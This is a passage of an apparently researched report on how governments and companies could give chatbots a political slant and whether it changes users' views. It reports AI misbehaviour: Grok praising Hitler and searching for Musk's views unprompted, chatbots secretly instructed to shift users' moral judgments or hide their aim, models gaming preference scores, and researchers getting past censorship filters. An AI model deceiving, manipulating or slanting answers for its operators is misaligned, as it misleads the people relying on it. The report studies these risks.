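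This suggests that restricting the sources a chatbot searches is an easy way to give it a political line. For example, the UAE and Iran both claim three islands in the Gulf. If a ministry's chatbot searched only the Emirati state news agency, it would probably present the Emirati claim as settled, even if OpenAI had not changed the model.

### What China requires

The Chinese government uses regulation to shape chatbots' answers rather than relying on training data. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

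Article 4 requires generated content to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and, nominally, democracy and freedom. It bans false information, content that harms the nation's image, and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination and make answers more accurate, and Article 7 calls for truthful and diverse training data. A company whose chatbot gave an accurate but embarrassing account of a protest would have trouble meeting all these requirements.

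When providers discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. They must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. Services that could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, describes how companies should assess both the training data and the finished model.

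The final rules are milder than the government's first draft, from April 2023. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, the government dropped fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and asked companies for effective measures instead of perfect results. But regulators can still suspend a service and punish companies under other laws. The refusals measured in Chinese models suggest that companies take the rules seriously.

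### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should put accuracy and objectivity first and admit when the evidence is uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

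On their own, these principles resemble OpenAI's rule on objectivity. But the order names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it calls "pervasive and destructive". It lists falsifying facts about race or sex as a feature of DEI, which any honest developer should avoid, but it also lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A company that wanted to keep its federal contracts might train its model to avoid these two subjects, even though researchers study both. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* criticised the approach.

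In practice the order is fairly lenient. Companies can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing their system messages, specifications or test results, so they may keep a slant if they are open about it. An agency that finds a violation must give the company reasonable time to correct it. If the agency then ends the contract, the company pays for removing the system.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, explained how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) omits the words "such as DEI" from its definition of neutrality, though the order still includes them. Agencies must at least ask sellers for a usage policy, technical summaries, instructions for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about system messages, filters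 and any changes made to comply with another government's rules.

That last question could apply to OpenAI's work in the UAE. If OpenAI altered a model to comply with Emirati law and then offered the same model to an American agency, the agency could ask what had changed. The agency would learn less about a separate Emirati version, because the questions concern the product it is buying.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. In August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies objected to the "unbiased AI principles" and other parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

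The GSA issued the clause around 1 October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Later that month the Pentagon told its buyers how to apply the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The OMB guidance expires in December 2027 unless the agency extends it.

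### A law and a purchasing rule

The Decoder mentions the two countries in one breath, but their rules differ in almost every practical respect.

| | China's 2023 measures | The US order and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Federal agencies and the companies that sell them language models |
| What they demand | Core socialist values; no content that harms the nation's image or incites subversion | Accuracy, and no deliberate partisan slant unless the company discloses it |
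| Penalty | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service; prosecution if a crime is involved | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the system |
| Chance of appeal | None in the measures, though other Chinese laws allow challenges to official penalties | Time to correct the fault, then an ordinary contract dispute; the order creates no new right to sue |
| Foreign services | The state can block them | Same terms as for American sellers |

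An American company that dislikes the order can stop selling to the government and still offer its chatbot to everyone else, but a company in China that rejects the rules has no lawful way to serve the public. The order says that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" what models do in the private market, while the Chinese measures do regulate it.

The American rule could still affect ordinary users. Companies often sell government agencies much the same model they sell everyone else, and may find it simpler to change that model than to maintain two. Trump evidently wanted the effect to spread. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he used the signing to encourage "all American companies" to reject what he called Marxism in technology, and said other countries did not want it in their AI models either.

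These documents give less support to The Decoder's claim about spreading worldviews abroad. China's measures cover only services offered in mainland China and set no political requirements for exported models. Trump signed an order the same day to promote American AI around the world, as TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* reported, but a programme to sell chips and software need not have a cultural aim. The Decoder is right that both governments try to influence what models say, but its sentence leaves out how much more the Chinese government can compel.

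Of the two products planned for the UAE, the tuned version resembles the models covered by the American order, because a government is buying it for its own use. The global version is closer to a chatbot in China, because it has to follow general speech laws. But the American order calls for sellers to avoid a hidden slant, and Semafor's source said the UAE government hoped for a slant in its own favour.

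### Whether it matters who chose the slant

If every model has a slant, Emirati officials could fairly ask why theirs would be worse than the one ChatGPT already has. Staff at an American company decided how the global version should sound, without input from Abu Dhabi. In Bladon and Bent's tests, both American models became less favourable to China during post-training, and few people would call that a political line. Buyl and colleagues think results like theirs may persuade governments to support models that better reflect local views, and consider variety among models healthy. By this argument, a line that favoured the monarchy would differ from existing slants only in degree, and the sensible remedy would be to disclose it to users.

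But the argument from variety depends on competition. Mouffe wants opposing views to confront each other, and Buyl and colleagues want regulators to prevent a few models from dominating. UAE residents could compare a ministry's chatbot with the global version, but Emirati law would limit both, and anyone who published the opposing case could go to prison.

The argument from culture has a similar weakness. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, explains why the model's developers filtered Russian-language web text on certain subjects. Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's, so the remaining text reflects that suppression, not a consensus in Russian society. Removing that text was itself a political choice, but the reasoning applies equally to the UAE. Praise for the rulers may well be sincere, but while insulting the president is a crime, published text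 can't show how many people agree with it.

People who think an ordered slant differs in kind from other slants would point to its purpose. A developer who makes a model too progressive or too hostile to China has usually made a mistake or followed a habit, and has little reason to defend the result once people notice. In 2024, for example, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones, an episode Waight and colleagues also mention. A ruler protected by a slant has reason to defend it and the power to punish the people most likely to notice it.

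Purpose does not fully distinguish the cases. The scripted articles in Waight and colleagues' study were meant to protect China's rulers, and they probably influenced OpenAI's models without OpenAI choosing it. Emirati state media may be influencing the global version in a similar way, on a smaller scale. Whether a flattering answer about a ministry comes from scraped news or an official's request makes no difference to the reader.

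The source of the flattery affects whether the answer can improve. OpenAI can treat flattery that came from scraped news as a fault and train it away without asking anyone, but if the Emirati government had ordered it, OpenAI would need its customer's consent to remove it. An ordered political line is therefore worse than an inherited one, even when both produce the same words, and a notice to users would only partly make up for that.

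## Whether a political line can be trained into a chatbot and hold

Albergotti ended his February article with the opinion that governments will find AI models much harder to control than social media. If he is right, it matters less who may order a political line, because a line that the chatbot often fails to follow would do little harm.

His reasons are mostly technical. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so nobody can check all its answers in advance, and users can sometimes get a model to drop its restrictions. Open-weight models are also becoming small enough to run on a smartphone, where no company or ministry can supervise them. Albergotti imagines dissidents sharing models they have fine-tuned to question their rulers. He still expects OpenAI and its rival Anthropic to do good business, because plenty of people only want help with their work.

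Those people are a problem for his argument. Someone who uses a chatbot only for work has little reason to look for a way round its restrictions, but a slant would still reach them through the policies it summarises and the reports it drafts for them.

The comparison with social media also leaves out an advantage that chatbots give the censor. A chatbot company produces every answer itself, while a social network has to find forbidden posts among the millions its users write. A forbidden answer that slips through also reaches only one person unless that person shares it, whereas a post can reach the whole country within an hour.

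Albergotti is right that answers vary, because a language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one partly at random. Suppose a tuned chatbot gave the government's account 95 per cent of the time. Out of a million answers, 50,000 would depart from it, enough to embarrass the government repeatedly. But if the answers varied independently, someone who asked ten such questions would have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of getting only the government's account, and would rarely see more than two exceptions.

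### Training a slant into the model

Fine-tuning on example answers is the most direct way to give a chatbot a political line. Trainers write several thousand questions about the country, in Emirati Arabic, standard Arabic and English, and pair each with the answer the government would like. The slanted answer about the majlis in the earlier illustration could be one of these answers.

The model then goes through each example word by word. For each word, the training software records a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. The penalty is 1.61 when p is 0.2 and 0.22 when p is 0.8. The software then changes the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Trainers usually mix in ordinary questions so that the model does not get worse at other tasks.

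Training a chatbot on examples works well for tone and framing, as long as users' questions resemble those examples. A question the trainers did not foresee, such as a comparison of labour law in six Gulf states, may still get the global version's usual answer. The slant can also spread to unrelated questions, so that someone who asks about a headache gets praise for the health ministry. Users would notice that, but they would hardly notice a slant that worked as intended, since nothing on the screen shows how the model used to answer.

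In preference training, the model produces two answers to the same question and a rater picks the one that presents the government better, so nobody has to write the ideal answer. A second model learns from many such choices to give any answer a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), so if A scores two points higher, the rater would choose it about 88 per cent of the time.

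The chatbot then answers many new questions, and the software adjusts it to raise r − βD, where D measures how far the chatbot has moved from the original model and β sets how heavily that movement counts against the score. A high β keeps the chatbot close to the global version, so its political line is faint. Lowering β strengthens the line, but the chatbot may then learn tricks that raise its score, such as ending every answer with a compliment to the leadership.

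Preference training is particularly effective at shaping a chatbot's emphasis, such as which facts come first and how much space critics get. A reader is unlikely to notice this without seeing the answers that raters rejected.

A trained slant normally sits in parameters that the model also uses for grammar and arithmetic, and nobody can identify which ones produce it. Despite Albergotti's remark about "new layers", it therefore can't normally be removed later as a separate part. Low-rank adaptation does add a separate component, but engineers often merge it into the original parameters afterwards. OpenAI could always return to an earlier copy of the model, but a ministry or a user would have to use the version they were given.

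A trained slant can also survive further training. Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 extra pre-training on Chinese state articles, then ordinary post-training in English, and the model still favoured the Chinese government. The slant was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and less to Korean. There was also some effect in English.

For the UAE, this suggests that a line trained only in Arabic would be weaker in English, which many foreign residents use. It might carry over better to Urdu, which is written in a form of the Arabic script, than to Hindi. The trainers could close the gap by adding examples in each language, but they would need raters who could judge those examples.

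### Steering it with instructions and filters

A system message is most useful for specific subjects, especially those on which the official position may change. If a quarrel with a neighbouring state ended, the provider could rewrite the message, whereas changing a trained slant would require new training.

The weakness of a system message is that the model has to interpret it. An instruction to "respect national values" might make one answer about divorce law slightly warmer and block the next. The model may also follow the instruction less closely when a user asks for something that conflicts with it, or late in a long conversation. Users cannot normally read the system message, but they may suspect there is one if the same phrase keeps appearing in unrelated answers.

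Filters work outside the model. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) measured them in five Chinese chatbots. In March 2025 the researchers asked each chatbot 80 questions, which three experts on Chinese censorship had helped to choose. They asked each question five times in each of English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They also recorded the traffic between the chatbots' servers and the browser to tell a filter's block from a refusal by the model. The table shows the share of questions that a filter blocked at least once.

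| Chatbot | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Doubao's low figures do not make it an open chatbot, because they leave out anything the model itself refused or slanted.

Filters on questions were very consistent. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese. Oddly, though, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when asked in English, but usually answered both in full in Chinese.

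The services filtered answers inconsistently. In 349 cases a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it blocked all five attempts in only 29 of those cases. The model words its answer differently on each attempt, and the filter reacts to particular words. DeepSeek, for example, tended to block its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because a correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name.

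Users can often tell when a filter has blocked an answer. In DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, the answer sometimes appeared briefly before an error message replaced it, and Baidu-Chat sometimes showed only the first word or two. Filters on questions were easier to miss. When DeepSeek blocked a question, it gave no warning, and the reply looked much like a refusal by the model.

Although the researchers eventually got past every filter they tested, filters still seem the most dependable way to stop a chatbot from discussing a short list of subjects. They would be less useful to a government that wanted its chatbot to seem candid, because users who see an answer vanish halfway through can tell that somebody objected to it.

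### What Chinese models refuse and get wrong

Chinese law requires chatbots to follow official values, so Chinese models are the closest thing to a large trial of political control. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They asked their questions through developer interfaces, not the chat websites.

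In June 2023 Pan and Xu drew up 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when the researchers left out the refusals.

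The errors are more relevant to a political line because a user may not recognise them. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key facts of a correct answer, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for OpenAI's models. BaiChuan's rate was also low, at roughly 8 per cent, perhaps because it refused so many of the questions it might have got wrong.

Pan and Xu found that the inaccurate answers took several forms. When they asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model disputed the question, replying that no official information in China described him as an activist. Another said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and left out the system that blocks foreign websites. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear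 weapons. The answer about Liu may be an ordinary mistake by a model with little information about him. The answer about the internet is closest to the line the UAE reportedly hoped for, since it sounds complete and contains no obvious falsehood.

Pan and Xu looked separately at the 30 least sensitive questions to see whether Chinese models were worse in general or more likely to refuse on any topic. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which fits the idea that censored training text contributes, but language made much less difference than country of origin.

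ChatGLM had the fewest refusals of the Chinese models and was the only one whose tested version predated the August 2023 rules. The rules may explain the difference, but so may ChatGLM's origin in a university, and Pan and Xu warn that their study cannot prove what caused the refusals.

The Oversight Board's test of ten models helps to distinguish the effects of training from those of filters. It ran two DeepSeek models on cloud services based mainly in the United States, with the services' filters switched off. The models still refused 30 and 35 per cent of requests for flyers and poems critical of restrictive countries, compared with 4 and 7 per cent for freer countries. The tendency to refuse therefore seems to be in the models themselves.

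But the same test shows that refusals are a poor sign of state control. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 per cent of the requests about restrictive countries and none of the others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 per cent of the requests about restrictive countries and 16 per cent of the others. Neither company has to follow Chinese rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost alike, refusing 24 and 23 per cent. If outsiders ever get to test the UAE version, and it is built on GPT-5.2, they could compare its refusal rate with these figures. A much higher rate for requests to criticise Emirati leaders would need explaining.

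*DeepSeek's double life*, Gazzetta's November 2025 experiment on labour organizing, shows how users experience such control. The testers gave DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini five situations that Chinese workers might face, from basic rights in an electronics factory to a protest by delivery drivers. When they asked DeepSeek directly how to strike, it began to answer, then deleted the text and suggested another subject. Asking the same question again could produce a different result.

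DeepSeek was helpful on less sensitive matters. It confirmed that the "996" schedule, 9am to 9pm, six days a week, is illegal, and offered the telephone numbers of local offices in Hangzhou unprompted. But when the testers criticised China's official union federation, DeepSeek replied that the federation and its branches "firmly stand with the working class". A single model can thus combine useful local knowledge, a content restriction and a political line, and the useful knowledge may make users more inclined to trust the political line.

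ChatGPT discussed independent unions freely but suggested that workers contact an organization that had closed years earlier. Gazzetta did not count refusals, and five situations are too few to estimate a rate. It mainly concludes that a researcher with time to experiment can get a good deal of information from DeepSeek, while a factory worker with an urgent question sees the answer deleted.

These studies mostly measure what models leave out or get wrong. The most recent evidence on favourable answers comes from Solomon Messing, who worked on the *Nature* study with Waight and repeated parts of it on newer models in 2026. Every model he tested still described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

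Messing also had a language model judge pairs of answers from nine current models, then used the judge's choices to rank the models with the same kind of formula as in preference training. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages. Some of its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

This is probably the best evidence that a political line can hold. The slant has lasted into a new generation of DeepSeek's models and appears in a language that Chinese censors have less reason to worry about. But a ranking can't show how far a model is from neutral, and nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much of the slant comes from deliberate post-training and how much from the text the model learned from. Chinese companies also work under a regulator that audits their models. OpenAI would be building a line for one customer while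 trying to keep it out of its other products.

### How Grok's instructions misfired

In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to users on X, went wrong several times after changes to its instructions. According to PolitiFact, X users discovered in February that someone had altered Grok to leave Elon Musk out of its answers about people who spread misinformation.

On 14 May someone bypassed xAI's review process and changed Grok's instructions again. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to a company statement quoted in IT-Online. The topic was an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok began to raise in replies to unrelated questions. Sam Altman joined in the mockery with a post that imitated Grok's sudden changes of subject. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten its reviews and have staff watch for such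 incidents around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

The worst failure came in July, soon after xAI edited Grok's published instructions over a holiday weekend. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reported that the new text included an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". A few days later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

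xAI later published a fairly detailed explanation. On the night of 7 July, an update to the software around the model had added a set of old instructions by mistake. They stayed in place for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on X. Its engineers then experimented with the instructions to find out which lines were responsible, and blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two asked it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human in an engaging way.

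Two of the three lines had no political content. xAI said the lines together made Grok prioritize engaging replies over its other values and echo the hateful posts in a thread. The company had not changed the model itself. It had an obvious interest in blaming an accident, and its explanation omits the deliberate edits made that weekend.

Grok 4, released that same month, had another fault. When people asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said, apparently without being told to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the model's system message called for sources representing all sides of a contentious question. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for the company's view to match it. xAI changed the instructions to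 require independent analysis.

Similarly, a chatbot whose system message introduces it as the assistant of an Emirati ministry might start looking up the ministry's position on disputed questions, even if neither OpenAI nor the government had asked for a political line. To prevent this, someone would have to anticipate the problem and explicitly instruct the chatbot to do otherwise.

Grok's failures support Albergotti's view that models are hard to steer precisely. They are weaker evidence that steering doesn't last, because the failures that became public were crude. If the May change had only made Grok slightly more sympathetic to one side when people asked about South Africa, it might have gone unnoticed for months. Grok's mistakes are also public, whereas a ministry's chatbot would answer one person at a time, perhaps behind a login, and government employees would be best placed to notice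 a fault.

### Which users could avoid it

Albergotti thinks OpenAI risks losing users in strict countries to open-weight models, which do let people avoid some restrictions. Ablove and colleagues note that the filters on Chinese chatbots are part of the companies' online services and are absent from the open-weight versions of the models. Someone who runs a model on their own computer also decides what goes into the system message, but any slant from training is still in the model they download.

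People with the right skills can try to train a political line out of a model. Pan and Xu's comparison included a version of Llama 2 that its makers had altered to be less restricted. It had the highest refusal rate of the five American models, but that rate was only 2.8 per cent.

A phone can now hold a useful model. A model with four billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about two gigabytes, less than many games. It would be much weaker than ChatGPT, probably most of all in Emirati Arabic, and without a connection it would have no information about last week's arrests. Open-weight models also differ in how readily they produce criticism of Gulf rulers. In the Oversight Board's test, Llama 4 Maverick wrote four out of five flyers against the Saudi crown prince. DeepSeek-V3 refused to write one against the Saudi government and mentioned Saudi law, although the request came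 from Australia.

In the UAE, the dissidents in Albergotti's example could download a model privately, but anyone who shared a version trained to mock the rulers would risk prosecution under the laws on insulting the state.

For most residents, the simpler alternative to a government chatbot is the global version of ChatGPT. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, according to Pan and Xu, so users there cannot easily compare its answers with a domestic chatbot's. UAE residents can make that comparison, at least where Emirati law does not restrict both chatbots. A political line would therefore be easier to escape in the UAE than in China, if people had a reason to look elsewhere.

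Many users would not notice the restrictions. Pan and Xu point out that people who know a lot about politics often ask sensitive questions just to test the system, and learn little from the result. People who know less ask because they want the facts, so they are the ones harmed by a refusal or a false answer. They are also less likely to realise that anything is missing, because a chatbot nearly always gives some reply. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions near the site praise Mao Zedong. A tourist would probably have taken the refusal for a glitch.

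Civil servants, the users OpenAI's officials mentioned in February, have the least choice because their government can decide which chatbots they use at work. Few would install a private model to check what the approved one told them about their own ministry.

How much the leaks matter also depends on what the government wants. If it wants a content restriction, such as no satire of the president, a single failure can be a crime under Emirati law and a scandal once someone posts it. Albergotti's doubts are well founded here, because it will always be difficult to prevent every failure in models that vary their wording. A political line can be effective despite far more failures. A newspaper that supports the government keeps its slant even if it occasionally prints a critical column, and a chatbot that gave the official account of housing policy nineteen times out of twenty would still give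 it to nearly everyone who asked.

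## Whether a slanted chatbot changes what its users think

The Decoder expected even small changes to a chatbot to have lasting effects. Many published experiments on chatbots and political opinion help to test this, but in most of the large ones, researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. A ministry's chatbot would more probably answer the user's question and make the government look good in passing.

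### Chatbots told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants in the main condition spent an average of nine minutes discussing one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

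The researchers fine-tuned open-weight models on a selection of the most successful conversations and detected no increase in persuasiveness. They measured a gain of 2.3 points when a model instead drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would shift the user's views most. A company could therefore train a chatbot to hold a political line without making it better at convincing people.

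Opinions of famous politicians are harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), opinions shifted by 2 to 3 points out of 100, which is still more than political advertising usually achieves. When the chatbot argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs instead, the shift reached double digits. The effects were also larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, Scientific American reported. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

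Emiratis have had all their lives to form a view of the ruling family, so a chatbot would probably change that view as little as chatbots changed Americans' views of Trump. It might have more effect on views of a new labour rule or housing programme, which, like the ballot measure, people have had less time to form an opinion about.

More recent models are very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply, and a chatbot limited to favourable information about a government could supply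 a great deal of it.

### Chatbots that only slant their answers

The closest test of framing without persuasion is Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They gave 1,912 Americans short summaries of two historical events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote either by default or after the researchers induced it to take a liberal or conservative angle. All the summaries were factually accurate. Afterwards, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

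Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal version made readers 0.21 points more liberal on average, and the conservative version made them 0.11 points more conservative. These shifts equal 0.28 and 0.13 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions are spread. The conservative version worked mainly on people who were already conservative. GPT-4o's ordinary summary also made readers 0.1 points more liberal than Wikipedia's did. Someone in the UAE would be choosing between a tuned ChatGPT and the ordinary one, so the more relevant figure is the 0.21-point gap between the conservative version and GPT-4o's default.

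These effects are small and come from reading a few paragraphs. Conversation may have larger effects, since Hackenburg's 2025 study found that talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans converse freely with GPT-3.5. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral, and did not tell participants that it might be biased. In one task, people asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Four in five began by asking what the subject was, much as they would with a search engine.

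In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services and asked the chatbot to comment on their first draft. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different themes, such as security or fairness. The slanted answer about the majlis works in roughly the same way. An official who asks a chatbot to comment on a draft budget would be in a similar position to Fisher's participants.

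Officials also use chatbots to write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an assistant suggested sentence endings that favoured one side. The writers' attitudes shifted towards that side, and most did not notice the bias or its influence. Attitudes shifted less among people who only read the suggestions as text. A political line might therefore influence officials more in a drafting tool than in a chatbot's answer, because they end up writing it themselves.

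### How long the effects last

Most effects shrink quickly. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg's team, 36 to 42 per cent of the initial effect remained a month after people's conversations with GPT-4o. In Lin's American experiment, about a third remained after a month.

The exception is a small Hong Kong study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), in which 53 young adults rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. One example was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. Participants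 found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they probably did not notice what it was doing.

The effect's growth over two weeks is surprising because both of the larger studies found that effects faded. The chatbot argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones, but extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle the second time people give them, even without a chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this out, but only 47 people returned for the follow-up and 26 contributed to the figures on strictness, so the result needs repeating with a larger group.

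All these studies followed people after one short session, but a civil servant might consult the same chatbot every working day. Each answer could renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or people could learn to discount a source that always praises the ministry. Television is a rough guide to the effects of repeated exposure. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the launch of the conservative channel Fox News in 1996 led 3 to 8 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican. The Decoder's claim about lasting effects is therefore plausible for a chatbot that people use regularly, but the experiments have not tested it.

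### Whether warnings or knowledge protect people

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 people in the UK talk to a chatbot that was promoting a policy. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including one to hide its aim.

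*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) used a vaguer text, which warned all but a control group of its 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and that their answers may be one-sided. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) told some of its 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. ChatGPT then tried to correct a mistaken belief they held about economics.

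| What users learned | Experiment | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected (12.6 points without the label, 13.1 with it) |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Cut by half, to 6.3 points |
| Chatbots can have orders to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | Cut by 46% |
| The chatbot leans against their party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Cut by 23% to 28%, depending on the wording |
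| The writing assistant is biased | *Biased AI Writing Assistants* | None detected |

At least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot, with or without the AI label, which is probably why the label failed. Information about the chatbot's purpose worked much better, though it never removed the effect entirely and may become less effective as people get used to seeing it.

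The failure of warnings about writing assistants is harder to explain. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "we told people before, and after, to be careful", but "nothing helped". Perhaps warnings work by making people argue back, as DiGiuseppe and Robison saw in their transcripts, and people have nobody to argue with when the biased words appear in their own sentences. In Fisher's experiments, 54 per cent of people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the bias unaided. Their views shifted about as much as those of people who did not, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

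OpenAI's notice about legal omissions would tell users more than an AI label does, but it would not warn them that the remaining text favours one side. A ministry could give users that warning by publishing the chatbot's instructions. It would have little reason to do so if the instructions contained a political line, and OpenAI's rules allow it to keep them confidential.

Warnings also have drawbacks. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued for what most economists believe, so the participants who resisted it kept more of their mistaken beliefs. They also trusted AI less afterwards. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI, which makes it the more promising kind of warning for a public campaign.

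Knowing about an issue seems to help people resist persuasion only a little. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg's team, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people's own estimate of their knowledge made no difference to how well the warning worked. Fisher's team found some sign that people who knew more about AI were swayed less, but the team did not assign that knowledge at random, so other differences between people may explain the result.

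### Whether the results apply in the UAE

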